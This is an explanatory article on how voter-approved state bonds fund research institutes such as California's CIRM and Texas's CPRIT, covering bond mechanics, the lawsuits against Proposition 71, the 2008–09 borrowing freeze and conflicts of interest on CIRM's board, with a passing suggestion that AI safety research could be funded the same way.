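# State research institutes financed by voter-approved bonds: CIRM, CPRIT and the case for AI safety research

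## How voters can fund research with state borrowing

A voter-approved research bond is a loan that a state's voters authorize their government to take out to pay for scientific research. American states have long borrowed in this way for roads, schools and prisons, but borrowing for laboratory grants is newer. It began in 2004, when California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to spend it. Texas voters followed in 2007 with $3 billion for the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT). Voters in both states later approved more, and in November 2026 Californians added $8.4 billion for research on the immune system.

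These sums are modest compared with total American research spending. Medical research and development alone received about $300 billion in 2023, with companies and agencies such as the federal National Institutes of Health as the major sources, according to the California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*, the official guide to the 2026 measure. The bonds are of interest mainly because they can support a field for a decade or more and lawmakers have limited power to take the money back. A state could in principle hold the same kind of vote on AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable and controllable and prevent them from causing serious harm, including by developing ways to test and monitor them.

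### The ordinary way: an appropriation

A state normally pays for research, like most things, through an appropriation, a law in which the legislature lets an agency or university spend a stated sum, usually for one or two years. California budgets every year and Texas every two years. Much of the money comes from the General Fund, the main state account, which holds revenue not reserved by law for a particular purpose and pays for schools, health care and prisons. California also has more than 500 special funds for earmarked taxes and fees, and separate bond funds for borrowed money. These three kinds of fund supply $351.7 billion of the state's $538.9 billion budget for 2026–27, according to the California Budget & Policy Center. Federal money makes up the rest.

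When an appropriation runs out, the program has to compete in the next budget with everything else the state does, and in a bad year lawmakers can shrink it or drop it. Bad years are not rare. California faced a projected General Fund shortfall of $11.8 billion for 2025–26, which lawmakers closed partly from reserves, according to the California State Treasurer's Office's *Debt Affordability Report* (2025). A laboratory that has hired people for a five-year project cannot easily adjust to funding that may change with each budget. The opening findings of Proposition 38, the 2026 immunology measure, state that research needs a "steady and reliable source of funding" to avoid interruption by shortages, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*.

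Lawmakers can make funding somewhat steadier themselves by passing a continuous appropriation, which lets an agency spend without a new vote each year. But a later legislature can repeal it like any other ordinary law.

### What a bond changes

When a state issues a general obligation bond, it borrows from investors and promises to repay them, with interest, from general tax revenue. It backs the promise with its "full faith and credit", which irrevocably commits it to use its taxing powers as far as full and prompt payment requires, according to the California State Treasurer's Office's *State General Obligation Bonds*. The pledge doesn't give investors a claim on any particular source of money. In California, only public schools and public higher education have a higher claim on state revenue than bond repayment.

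Voters have a say in state borrowing because state constitutions restrict debt. Justice Mosk wrote for the California Supreme Court, in a case about hospital loans, that since 1879 the state's legislature has been able to create a debt above $300,000 only through a bond law that specifies the use of the funds and wins two-thirds of each house and a majority of the voters. The limit is so low that practically any substantial borrowing needs an election. The California Constitution's *Article XVI Public Finance* (2026) also allows the state to spend the money only on the purpose named in the bond law or on repaying the debt, so it cannot spend money from stem cell bonds on prisons.

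Research is an unusual use of state bonds, which mainly pay for long-lasting infrastructure such as bridges, dams and schools. *Overview of State Bond Debt*, a briefing by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, compares the bonds to a family's mortgage. Robert Kaplan, who wrote the official ballot argument against Proposition 38, objected that a road brings predictable benefits over the years in which taxpayers pay for it, while many lines of research never yield a marketable treatment. Supporters of research bonds answer that cures, when they come, also last. Kaplan's objection is serious, and it applies to any field whose results are hard to predict.

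Voters approve the maximum amount the state may borrow, and the state can take years to borrow all of it. When the Legislative Analyst's Office prepared its 2026 briefing, California was repaying about $80 billion of bonds from the General Fund and had yet to sell another $40 billion that voters and lawmakers had approved. Of the $5.5 billion in stem cell bonds that voters authorized in 2020, $4.03 billion remained unsold on June 30, 2026, according to the State of California's *Statement of General Obligation Bond & Commercial Paper Debt* (2026).

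### One dollar, from vote to repayment

Proposition 38 takes effect on the fifth day after California's Secretary of State files the official statement of the vote. At that point, the state only has permission to borrow the measure's $8.4 billion.

The State Department of Public Health must select a nonprofit research institute, which will receive half the money. To start a bond sale, the institute writes to the department that it needs funds, and the department must then ask a finance committee to issue bonds. The committee consists of the state's Treasurer, Controller and Director of Finance, and any two of them can act for it. They decide whether a sale is "necessary or desirable" and how large to make it, which gives them discretion over the pace of borrowing. The legislature does not vote on these sales.

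The Treasurer then sells bonds to investors, mainly bond funds and individual savers, followed by banks and insurance companies. The bonds are sold in portions so that the state does not start paying interest on money before laboratories are ready to use it. One sale often raises money under several bond laws. On April 8, 2026, California sold $740 million of bonds, partly for the 2020 stem cell law and partly for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the California State Treasurer's Office's *State Treasurer Fiona Ma Announces Sale of $740 Million* (2026). Some of the proceeds paid off commercial paper, which consists of short-term notes that the state later replaces with long-term bonds. Proposition 38 also lets the Director of Finance advance cash from the General Fund against bonds that the committee has authorized but the Treasurer has not yet sold. The state repays the advance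 with proceeds from the sale.

The bond money goes into a dedicated research fund. Proposition 38 appropriates everything in the fund "without regard to fiscal years", which is a continuous appropriation, so the department can spend the money without going back to the legislature. Proposition 1, a housing bond on the same ballot, set aside $750 million for one program "to be appropriated by the Legislature", in the words of the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, so lawmakers still have to vote to release that money. Borrowing therefore frees a program from the yearly budget only when it comes with a continuous appropriation.

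Next comes the grant. Half of the Proposition 38 money goes to the one institute, and researchers compete for the other half. A council of scientists and physicians from California universities and nonprofit institutes sets the criteria and accepts or rejects each application by majority vote. Two safeguards, common to most research funders, apply at this stage:

- **Peer review** is the assessment of a proposal by independent scientists in the same field. Proposition 38 allows the council to set up review panels, though it does not oblige the council to do so, and it disqualifies any reviewer who has a collaborative or commercial relationship with the applicant.
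- **Recusal** is a board member's withdrawal from a decision in which that member has an interest. A council member may not take part in awarding a grant to the member's own employer, but may vote on grants to other institutions in the same field.

Recusal is especially important in these programs because the people who best understand the science tend to work for the institutions that want the money. Under Proposition 38, only institutions represented on the council can win the competitive grants. The measure also relaxes California's general ban on officials having a financial interest in the contracts they make. For the council's grants, the ban applies only if a member stood to benefit and did not recuse themselves.

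After the council approves a project, the department signs an agreement with the university or institute, and the money pays for expenses such as a technician's time or a clinical trial. The state may spend no more than 2 percent of the money disbursed on administration.

The General Fund then repays the investors through yearly payments of principal and interest, called debt service. Proposition 38 makes a second continuous appropriation for these payments, so the legislature doesn't have to vote for them and can't quietly leave them out of a budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects them to run at $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, which is more than the state borrowed because it includes interest. Drafters can also delay the cost to the General Fund. A section of the stem cell bond law in the *California Code, Health and Safety Code* used bond proceeds to pay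 the early years' interest, which spared the General Fund while the research was getting started. Repayment still takes decades. In June 2026, California had about $719 million outstanding on the stem cell bonds of 2004, the last of which are due in 2039.

The process in Texas is similar but involves different offices. CPRIT decides how much to request and when it would prefer the bonds to be sold, and a separate agency, the Texas Public Finance Authority, sells them. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Issuance of General Obligation Bonds* caps sales at $300 million in a fiscal year, so a $3 billion authorization lasts at least ten years.

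### Two routes to the ballot

An initiative is a measure that citizens put on the ballot by gathering signatures. A referred measure is one that the legislature writes and sends to voters. Of the 14 measures that the California Secretary of State (2026) certified for the November 2026 ballot, five came from the legislature and nine from citizens. The ballot had one General Fund bond of each kind, a referred measure for housing and an initiative for immunology.

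The route to the ballot determines who writes the measure. In California, a bond referred by the legislature needs a two-thirds vote in each house, so it goes through committees and bargaining before voters see it. An initiative needs no lawmaker's consent, and its backers choose the agency's structure, board and conflict-of-interest rules. Texas has no statewide initiative, so its research funds exist only because lawmakers first agreed to put them on the ballot.

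### Statute or constitution

A measure can change ordinary law (statute) or amend the state constitution. The choice affects how easily lawmakers can undo the measure later. Legal protection of a program's money or rules from change by the legislature is usually called insulation.

A constitutional amendment gives the firmest protection, because neither the California nor the Texas legislature can change its state's constitution without voter approval. In California, an initiative to amend the constitution also needs more signatures than one to pass a statute (874,641 against 546,651 in 2026). But California cannot authorize bonds through a constitutional amendment, because Article XVI of its constitution requires every state bond measure to be a statute. The strongest protection the state can give borrowed research money is therefore the protection it gives initiative statutes.

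Under the California Constitution's *Article II*, lawmakers may amend or repeal an initiative statute only by passing another statute that voters then approve, unless the initiative itself permits changes without a vote. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* explains that California has two lawmaking bodies, the legislature and the electorate, and that they cannot keep reversing each other indefinitely because the electorate makes the final decision.

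Most drafters let the legislature amend their measure within limits they choose, since flaws in a law that can't be amended can hold back the program it creates. Proposition 38 allows amendments that further its purposes if two-thirds of each house passes them and the governor signs them, but it forbids any change to how the bond money is divided or what it may pay for. Proposition 37, a home loan initiative on the same ballot, set the threshold for amendments at just over 60 percent of each house.

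Even after voters have approved a bond law, Article XVI lets the legislature reduce the authorized debt to the amount already contracted, or repeal the law if the state has contracted no debt under it. Lawmakers have used this kind of power, at least in small ways; a 2012 statute cut the authorized totals of several old school, library and park bonds. It is less clear whether they could do the same to a recent citizens' initiative contrary to its own terms, because Article XVI describes a law that two-thirds of each house has passed, while Article II protects initiatives separately. The state must repay bonds it has already sold, even if the legislature no longer supports the research.

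Unlike California, Texas puts its bond authority in its constitution. The 2019 amendment, as the Texas Legislature drafted it, raised CPRIT's limit from $3 billion to $6 billion, but it provides only that the legislature "by general law may authorize" the bonds. On the plain wording, lawmakers can therefore decline to use this authority, though they cannot remove it without voter approval.

### The measures so far

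Voters in the two states have decided six such measures since 2004. Five use borrowing, while the sixth, which created the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT), follows the CPRIT model but draws on revenue the state already had (Evans, 2025). The closest result was California's in 2020, with 51.09 percent in favor in the certified count (Ballotpedia, *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*). Proposition 38 had 54 percent when the Associated Press called the race on November 9 (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research*). Californians are due to vote in March 2028 on another measure, a general science bond that the legislature referred to the ballot.

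| Year | State and measure | Sum | Yes votes | Source of money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | California, Proposition 71 (stem cells) | $3 billion | 59% | General obligation bonds | Nearly all bonds sold; repayment runs to 2039 |
| 2007 | Texas, Proposition 15 (cancer) | $3 billion | 61% | General obligation bonds | Now part of CPRIT's $6 billion limit |
| 2019 | Texas, Proposition 6 (cancer) | $3 billion more | 64% | General obligation bonds | CPRIT operating |
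| 2020 | California, Proposition 14 (stem cells) | $5.5 billion | 51% | General obligation bonds | CIRM operating; $4.03 billion unsold in June 2026 |
| 2025 | Texas, Proposition 14 (dementia) | $3 billion | Over two-thirds | Existing state revenue | DPRIT not yet operating, after a lawsuit |
| 2026 | California, Proposition 38 (immunology) | $8.4 billion | 54% | General obligation bonds | Approved; no bonds sold |

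## Proposition 71 and the lawsuits against it

California voters created CIRM because the federal government had largely declined to pay for embryonic stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can renew themselves and develop into many types of tissue, so scientists hoped to use them to treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal cord injuries. But to obtain the cells, researchers destroy human embryos, usually ones left over from fertility treatment. President George W. Bush objected to this on moral grounds. In August 2001 he limited federal grants to a small number of existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that laboratories keep growing from a single source. As late as 2007 the federal government spent only about $30 million a year on the field, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hurdle to stem cell funds cleared*.

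California's legislature passed laws supporting embryonic stem cell research in 2002 and 2003 but provided no money, according to *Moving Human Embryonic Stem Cells from Legislature to Lab*. Robert Klein, a Palo Alto real estate developer, then wrote Proposition 71 to put the question to voters and directed the campaign for it, the public broadcaster KQED reported when he sought a renewal in 2020. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)* lists the investor John Doerr and the philanthropists Herbert and Marion Sandler among the supporters. The opponents, whose campaign committee was named Doctors Patients and Taxpayers for Fiscal Responsibility, included the Catholic Common Good Foundation of California.

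Supporters promised medical and financial benefits. The measure's opening findings, reprinted in an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013), state that stem cells could treat a serious illness or injury in about half of California's families. Klein argued that the borrowing would be good for the state budget because the General Fund would pay nothing on the bonds for five years, new treatments would reduce health care costs, and the state would share in royalties.

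A Field Poll in August 2004 found voters almost evenly divided on Proposition 71, according to the Kaiser Daily Women's Health Policy Report's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure* (2004). In November, about 7 million people, or 59 percent, voted yes. Within days, experts told newspapers that cures could take a decade or more, according to California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined*.

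### What the measure protects and what it leaves open

California cannot authorize bonds through its constitution, so Klein divided the measure in two. A new Article XXXV of the constitution creates CIRM and gives it some basic protections, while ordinary statutes set up its board and authorize the debt.

Article XXXV establishes "a right to conduct stem cell research", including research on cells from surplus embryos. This prevents the legislature from banning the research by ordinary law, even when the state does not fund it. The right does not entitle any scientist to a grant, and it does not bind Congress, because federal law overrides state constitutions. The article also forbids CIRM to fund human reproductive cloning.

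The constitution also provides for CIRM's continuous appropriation and bars the legislature and the governor from transferring its money to other purposes. Lawmakers therefore cannot repeal the appropriation without a statewide vote. But the clause does not require anyone to sell bonds, and CIRM can spend only the money it has.

The bond act authorizes $3 billion, of which the state may issue no more than $350 million in a calendar year. Any unused part of the yearly limit carries over, so a year without sales delays CIRM's money without reducing the total. A six-member finance committee decides on each bond issue. Three members are state officials, the same three who make up the entire committee for the 2026 immunology bond. The others are CIRM's chair and two board members the chair picks. A majority is four, so CIRM's three members needed one state official's vote to borrow.

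The state paid the early interest out of bond proceeds, which spared the General Fund until the end of 2009 but left less money for research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Prop. 71's fine print contains surprises* put the reduction at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

The original board had 29 members. The governor, lieutenant governor, Treasurer and Controller appointed 20, of whom 12 came from universities, research institutes and life science companies and eight were advocates for patients with particular diseases. The chancellors of the five University of California campuses with medical schools appointed five more, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appointed one each. The board elected a chair and vice chair from candidates the four statewide officials had nominated. Members served six or eight years, and the officials who appointed them could not remove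 them.

This board made the final decision on every grant, so a hostile governor or legislature had no direct way to cancel a grant or replace the board. Elected officials could still change its membership as terms expired.

Klein also freed CIRM from many rules that bind other state agencies. Its employees are outside the civil service, and the board can pay them salaries comparable to those at medical schools. CIRM may hire outside lawyers, and it follows the University of California's bidding rules instead of most of the state's contracting code. It writes its own scientific and medical standards regardless of nearly all "current or future state laws" on stem cell research, so lawmakers cannot easily use regulation to obstruct its grants. The measure relaxes conflict-of-interest law for board members.

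CIRM still had to obey the state's open-meeting and public-records laws, with exceptions for matters such as unpublished research. It also had to commission a yearly outside audit for the state Controller to review. Proposition 71 capped CIRM's staff at 50 and its general administrative costs at 3 percent of the bond proceeds.

Proposition 71 barred lawmakers from amending its statutes for about three years. After that, an amendment needed the governor's signature and 70 percent of each house, so 13 of California's 40 senators could block it. The final bill had to be public for 14 days before each house passed it. An amendment also had to "enhance the ability of the institute" to further its grant and loan programs, so even a unanimous legislature could not use this procedure to weaken CIRM. Lawmakers could not use it to change the bond provisions at all.

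### The case against CIRM

Opponents went to court before CIRM had made any grants. On February 22, 2005, taxpayer and anti-abortion groups filed two suits in the California Supreme Court, which declined to hear them, according to California Healthline's *State Supreme Court Declines To Hear Lawsuits Challenging Constitutionality*. Opponents then turned to the lower courts. Two taxpayer groups, People's Advocate and the National Tax Limitation Foundation, sued in Alameda County on April 6. Their lawyers came from the Life Legal Defense Foundation, which opposes abortion and embryonic stem cell research. The California Family Bioethics Council sued in Sacramento County on July 8, and a court combined the two cases in August.

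The plaintiffs mainly argued that Proposition 71 violated a clause of the state constitution that forbids spending on any institution "not under the exclusive management and control of the State". They said CIRM's board was a private body of university and patient-group representatives whose grants nobody in state government could reverse. The Council also argued that the measure broke the constitution's rule limiting an initiative to one subject, that the ballot materials had misled voters, and that board members had conflicts of interest. The plaintiffs did not ask the courts to judge the morality of the research.

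Judge Bonnie Sabraw of the Alameda County Superior Court refused in November 2005 to dismiss the suits without a trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Lawsuits Survive Challenge*. She heard the evidence in February and March 2006 and upheld the whole measure on April 21. Sabraw found that CIRM operated like other state agencies. Its board members had taken an oath of office and disclosed their finances, and the board and its committees had held more than 40 public meetings, according to CIRM's *COURT UPHOLDS CONSTITUTIONALITY OF STEM CELL PROGRAM*.

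A three-judge panel of the California Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on February 26, 2007. Justice Pollak's opinion in *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2007) explains how much independence voters can give such an agency. Pollak reasoned that the state has enough control if it can define the public purpose of the money and ensure that the agency spends it for that purpose, even if the state cannot second-guess individual grants.

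Pollak concluded that CIRM met this test. Elected officials appointed or nominated 24 of the 29 board members, and the statute set rules for dividing the money and judging applications. The Controller could refuse a payment that the law did not authorize, and a taxpayer could ask a court to stop one. Pollak contrasted CIRM with a tax authority in Fresno that an earlier court had found unconstitutional because private groups chose 11 of its 13 directors.

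Klein's decision to establish CIRM in the constitution also narrowed the dispute. People's Advocate conceded that the agency was legitimate and challenged only the board, which the statutes had created. Pollak answered that the board was CIRM's governing body, not a separate entity, so its decisions were CIRM's decisions.

The claim that voters had been misled was partly about cost. The Legislative Analyst had estimated in the voter guide that repayment would total about $6 billion over 30 years, half of it interest. The Council cited a later letter in which the Treasurer said interest could cost $423 million more if the state had to sell only taxable bonds to collect royalties. In the same letter, the Treasurer mentioned a study released by the campaign that predicted up to $1.1 billion in royalties and license fees. Pollak held that the guide had given an estimate and described any savings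 or revenue from the research as unknown.

The plaintiffs' case was hard to win because California courts uphold an initiative unless it "clearly, positively, and unmistakably" violates the constitution. The case ended on May 16, 2007, when the state Supreme Court declined to review it. Cutler (2007) reported in *State Supreme Court Rejects Challenge, Clearing Way for Stem Cell Bond Initiative* that Justice Joyce Kennard voted to hear the appeal.

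### Nearly three years without bonds

The finance committee authorized the full $3 billion in bonds in May 2005, and no court had prohibited the state from selling them. But potential lenders feared that a ruling against CIRM would make their investments worthless, according to California Healthline's *Stem Cell Finance Committee Considers Alternate Funding Options*. The first sale took place on October 4, 2007, almost three years after voters approved Proposition 71.

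Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that he had thought the cases "very weak to begin with" (*Judge Upholds Stem Cell Initiative*). The lawsuits still blocked the bonds, because investors wanted certainty and the appeals took time. After losing at trial, Dana Cody, the lawyer who headed the Life Legal Defense Foundation, said her side had already achieved some of its aims (The Scientist, *California stem cell program is legal*).

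CIRM survived on two kinds of loan. In April 2006 the finance committee let it borrow up to $200 million through bond anticipation notes, short-term debts that the state repays from a later bond sale. The notes paid at most 5 percent interest, and buyers would lose their money if the state lost in court, according to California Healthline's *Bond Anticipation Notes Approved for Stem Cell Institute*. Few ordinary investors would accept such terms, so CIRM turned to philanthropists.

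Six individuals and foundations bought the first $14 million of notes, which paid for the training of 169 scientists. Nine buyers took another $31 million in November, according to CIRM's *$181 Million Headed For Stem Cell Institute* (2006). The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation bought $10 million of these, and the Sandlers' family foundation bought $5 million.

The larger loan, of up to $150 million, came from the state. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered it for CIRM in July 2006, the day after Bush vetoed a bill to expand federal funding. He used a section of Proposition 71 that, like the one in Proposition 38, allows General Fund advances against unsold bonds. Klein told the Los Angeles Times that he had worked out the arrangement with the governor's staff the day before (*State Takes Lead in Stem Cell Efforts*). Taxpayers bore the risk, since CIRM would not repay the loan if it lost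 the case.

Even then the money was slow to arrive. The loan needed approval from the finance committee, whose chair, Treasurer Phil Angelides, was running against Schwarzenegger for governor. In the fall the committee had not scheduled a meeting on the loan, according to California Healthline's *Stem Cell Agency Awaits Delayed State Loan*. The committee approved it on November 20, after the election. Proposition 71 allowed such a loan but did not guarantee it, so a governor who opposed the research could have left CIRM to rely on philanthropists.

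CIRM had used these loans to award $158 million in grants by May 2007. John Simpson of the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights saw one benefit in the delay, which gave CIRM time to write rules on matters such as the state's rights to discoveries. The October bond sale raised $250 million at 5.168 percent interest, and $48 million of it went to repay the notes, according to the California State Treasurer's *Treasurer Lockyer Announces Results of First Stem Cell Research Bond Sale* (2007).

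### The borrowing freeze of 2008–2009

A little over a year later, CIRM was short of money again, this time because of the global financial crisis. California faced a budget shortfall of $41 billion and had trouble selling bonds of any kind. The state had been lending cash from a pooled account to bond-funded projects until it could sell the bonds. On December 17, 2008, the board that ran the account stopped the loans. The freeze affected $3.8 billion in funding for about 5,600 projects, according to the California State Treasurer (2009). The California Department of Finance also ordered all state bodies that ran bond programs to stop authorizing new grants.

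Almost all of CIRM's income came from bonds, as the California Stem Cell Report (2009) noted, and the state had sold only about $250 million of them. CIRM had $158 million in cash in January 2009, but existing commitments would reduce this to $39.2 million by June, according to Stanford Medicine's *Stem cell agency delays funding new grants* (2009). Board members learned that CIRM's bonds would probably have to wait behind more urgent state projects even after sales resumed.

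At the end of January the board approved 26 training grants worth $58 million but held back the money until CIRM could afford to pay them. Consumer Watchdog's *California's Stem Cell Agency Is Running Out Of Cash* reported that Sherry Lansing, a board member and former film studio head, argued that delaying approval would send "a clear message that we are out of business". Klein proposed selling bonds privately, but he needed the agreement of Bill Lockyer, Angelides's successor as Treasurer.

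Proposition 71's legal protections held during these months, and lawmakers did not take CIRM's money or change its rules. But a continuous appropriation only lets an agency spend what is already in its fund, and CIRM depended on bond investors to fill it. Those investors were lending to the State of California, so they cared more about the state's finances than about the quality of CIRM's science. The legislature could also harm CIRM indirectly, through the state budget. Lockyer warned that bond financing would not fully recover until lawmakers and the governor agreed on a sound one.

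The freeze lasted 14 weeks, until the state sold general obligation bonds on March 25, 2009, according to Government Technology's *California High Speed Rail Gets Funds to Continue Engineering Design*. CIRM's finances had recovered by October 2011, when it had about $190 million in bond proceeds and was about to receive another $50 million, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Brown Hails $1.8 Billion Bond Sale as “Homegrown Economic Stimulus”* (2011).

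### Attempts to amend the measure

Most of the pressure to change CIRM's law came from people who wanted more oversight. In 2007, as the waiting period was running out, Senators Sheila Kuehl, a Democrat, and George Runner, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the agency's accountability to taxpayers, but it did not become law. An amendment that did pass, Senate Bill 1064 of 2010, removed the cap of 50 employees and required a performance audit every three years. The larger staff helped CIRM manage its grants, so the bill fit the rule that amendments must further the program.

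Senator John Moorlach went much further in February 2017, when he introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Constitutional Amendment No. 7* (2017), which would have repealed Article XXXV. The repeal would have needed a statewide vote, but the proposal never reached the ballot. Voters made the most extensive changes to CIRM's law in 2020, when they approved Klein's renewal measure, which enlarged the board and broadened the mission.

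## Conflicts of interest on CIRM's board

Much of the pressure for more oversight of CIRM came from worries about its board. Klein gave seats to leaders of the universities and research institutes most likely to apply for grants, so many of the people awarding the money worked for institutions that received it. Proposition 71 relied on recusal to handle these conflicts, and the courts accepted the arrangement. Critics replied that recusal works poorly when most of a board has a stake.

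### Who had a seat

Proposition 71 reserved five board seats for University of California campuses, four each for other universities, nonprofit research institutes and life science companies, and ten for patient advocates. The chair and vice chair could not work for an institution that might apply for CIRM funding.

The measure, which the Institute of Medicine reprinted, required most of the universities and institutes to have "demonstrated success and leadership in stem cell research", so they were bound to be strong applicants. A company executive, by contrast, could join the board only if the company was not developing stem cell therapies and had not applied to CIRM.

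The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, reported in *Stem Cell Research* (2009) that 18 of the board's 29 members represented institutions that could receive grants. The Institute of Medicine counted members whose institutions were actually receiving money and found 14 of 28 in August 2012, when one seat was vacant. Maryland's stem cell commission had a similar proportion, 7 of 15. CPRIT's board in Texas had no such members, but CPRIT still had a grant scandal in 2012.

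Klein defended the board as a source of expertise on every stage from the laboratory to the market. Joe Mathews, who co-wrote a book on California's government, said that sponsors of bond initiatives write in benefits for the groups whose backing they need. The two explanations are compatible, because the institutions with the most expertise were also valuable campaign allies.

### How a grant was decided

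In CIRM's early years, before researchers applied for a new round of grants, the board approved a "concept plan" setting out the round's purpose, rules and budget. The board member from the University of California, Davis, for example, could vote on a plan even if Davis was likely to benefit. One such plan created a $50 million network of clinics at five academic centers, all connected to board members, according to Capitol Weekly's *Those linked to stem cell board received more than $2.1 billion*.

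CIRM's staff then invited applications and checked whether each applicant was eligible. Eligible proposals went to a working group of 23 people. Fifteen were stem cell scientists from outside California, and only they scored the proposals, on a scale of 1 to 100. The other eight were the board's chair and seven of its patient advocates, who could join the discussion.

Using reviewers from other states removed the most obvious source of bias, but reviewers could still have friends, rivals or business partners among the applicants. CIRM required them to disclose such ties. It treated a payment of $5,000 from an applicant's institution as a conflict, while the National Institutes of Health set the threshold at $10,000. Auditors could inspect the disclosures but the public could not.

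These checks sometimes failed. The chair of the review group, John Sladek, resigned in 2011 because he had published papers with a consultant on one of the applications. In 2013 CIRM had to repeat the review of a $40 million genomics round because one reviewer, the biologist Lee Hood, had a conflict of interest that another reviewer pointed out only at the end of the session.

The board made the final decision in public. CIRM's lawyers first identified which members had conflicts with which applications. Members then voted on all the applications in a single vote, each saying yes in words such as "except those with which I have a conflict". The member from Davis could not discuss or vote on the biologist's proposal but could vote on one from Stanford, and Stanford's representative could vote on the biologist's.

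This could have allowed members to trade favors. The Little Hoover Commission warned of such "logrolling" but did not document a case of it. The minutes did not record individual votes or recusals, which made any pattern of such trades hard to detect. At a meeting in December 2008, all but six board members had to recuse themselves at some point. When the board awarded $271 million for laboratory buildings, only seven of the 29 members could take part in the final decision.

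Applicants the reviewers had turned down could petition the board directly. By October 2012, 32 percent of these petitions had succeeded, and the Institute of Medicine thought this undermined the reviewers' work.

The board usually followed the scientific reviewers' advice, though. By April 2009 it had approved 295 grants and departed from that advice 56 times, mostly to fund extra proposals from the reviewers' middle group. It rejected only three top-ranked proposals. A 2013 CIRM study found that the board had ratified 98 percent of the reviewers' decisions. Board members therefore had little influence over most individual grants. They had more influence over borderline proposals and petitions, and the most over the concept plans, for which nobody had to recuse themselves.

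### John Reed's letter

The best-known violation of the recusal rule was by John Reed, a board member and the president of the Burnham Institute, a research center in La Jolla. In 2007 CIRM's staff found that a scientist affiliated with Burnham did not meet the requirements for a $638,000 grant. On August 2 Reed sent the staff a letter of more than six pages, arguing that a refusal would set a "dangerous precedent". The California Stem Cell Report (2007) revealed the letter that November after a public-records request. Klein, then the board's chair, had suggested that Reed write it.

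The staff did not change their decision, and Burnham lost the grant. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog filed a complaint with the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's political ethics agency. State Controller John Chiang also asked for an inquiry. Reed stayed away from the board for more than a year while the commission investigated. The Sacramento Bee and Consumer Watchdog called on Klein to resign.

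The commission closed the case with a warning letter dated January 7, 2009, and did not fine Reed. It concluded that he had meant to influence a decision that could affect him financially, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Burnham's Reed Warned by State Ethics Agency on Conflict of Interest* (2009). It did not find that he had broken the law, because the staff's decision could not be appealed and so his letter could not have changed it, according to a news report reposted as Consumer Watchdog's *Calif. Panel Warns Stem Cell Agency Board Member*. The complainants, however, announced that he had violated ethical standards.

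In December 2007, soon after Reed's case came to light, CIRM disqualified ten applications, worth $31 million in all, because they included letters of support from board members who led the applicants' medical schools or institutes. CIRM called the violations innocent and blamed its own employees. Deans normally sign such letters, and some of the members had assumed this was allowed.

### StemCells Inc. and Alan Trounson

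StemCells Inc. was a California company founded by Irv Weissman, a Stanford scientist who had raised more than $1 million for the Proposition 71 campaign. In 2012 it asked CIRM for $20 million, and the reviewers rejected the proposal. Klein, who had left the board the year before, argued for it, and the board sent it for a second review. The reviewers rejected it again. Klein again argued for the company, and the board approved the award by 7 votes to 5, with 11 members disqualified. The board had never before funded a proposal that reviewers had rejected twice.

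No member is known to have broken a rule in that vote. But recusals had left a multimillion-dollar decision to 12 people, and the campaign's former leader was lobbying them on behalf of one of the campaign's fundraisers. CIRM awarded the company about $40 million in total that year, though the company later declined one of its two awards.

Alan Trounson stepped down as CIRM's president in April 2014 and remained an adviser until June 30. Seven days later, StemCells Inc. appointed him to its board of directors. At the time, the company had a $19.3 million CIRM loan that it might never have to repay, according to BioCentury's *CIRM*.

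CIRM learned of the appointment from a press release. Its new president, Randal Mills, acknowledged that state law allowed Trounson to take the position. But the law barred him from lobbying CIRM for the company for one year, and from helping the company with its existing loan. According to a CIRM statement, Mills told board members and staff not to communicate with Trounson about the company and ordered a review of CIRM's dealings with it. California Stem Cell Report's *California Stem Cell Agency and the Revolving Door* (2014) noted that Mills also promised not to take a job with a grant recipient for at least a year after leaving CIRM.

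CIRM found no evidence that Trounson had tried to help StemCells Inc. during the previous month, but it described its review as "severely" limited. The ethics commission told Trounson in February 2015 that it had insufficient evidence of a violation. The company paid him $443,500 in stock and cash over about two years, according to the California Stem Cell Report. No investigator showed that the prospect of a job had influenced Trounson while he ran CIRM, and the law did not require him to wait before accepting one.

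### Where the "nine tenths" figure comes from

News stories about CIRM often mention that about 90 percent of its early money went to institutions with ties to its board. The figure comes from *Stem cell cash mostly aids directors' interests*, a 2012 Sacramento Bee article by David Jensen, a retired journalist who had covered the agency on his blog, the California Stem Cell Report, since 2005. Jensen calculated that 92 percent of the awards, or roughly $1.5 billion of $1.7 billion, had gone to such institutions. He counted 27 of them, including any whose representative had already left the board.

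Some readers may associate the number with the Institute of Medicine, which published a critical review a few months later. IRE's *Universities with connections win most stem cell money* (2012), for example, mentioned the two together, though it credited Jensen with the calculation.

In 2009, the Little Hoover Commission separately estimated that more than 80 percent of about $694 million in grants had gone to institutions represented on the board. Its list of grants shows that the five University of California campuses with guaranteed seats had received about $276 million, or 40 percent of the total. Stanford had received $101 million.

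These figures show that conflicts were routine, but they are weak evidence of favoritism. Proposition 71 gave board seats to leading stem cell institutions, which would win most of the money in any fair competition. The commission thought a board with no ties to them would "very likely" have chosen the same group. Scientists from other states had recommended nearly all of the grants. Detecting favoritism would require comparing how often the board funded applicants with and without ties to it when reviewers had given them similar scores.

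Such a comparison would still miss any bias in the concept plans. Companies received less than 7 percent of the money up to 2012, and some of them complained that academics dominated the board. The journal Nature had warned in 2008 that the academic institutions might "hoard dollars". But in its first years CIRM mainly funded basic research, training and laboratories, which universities were well placed to provide.

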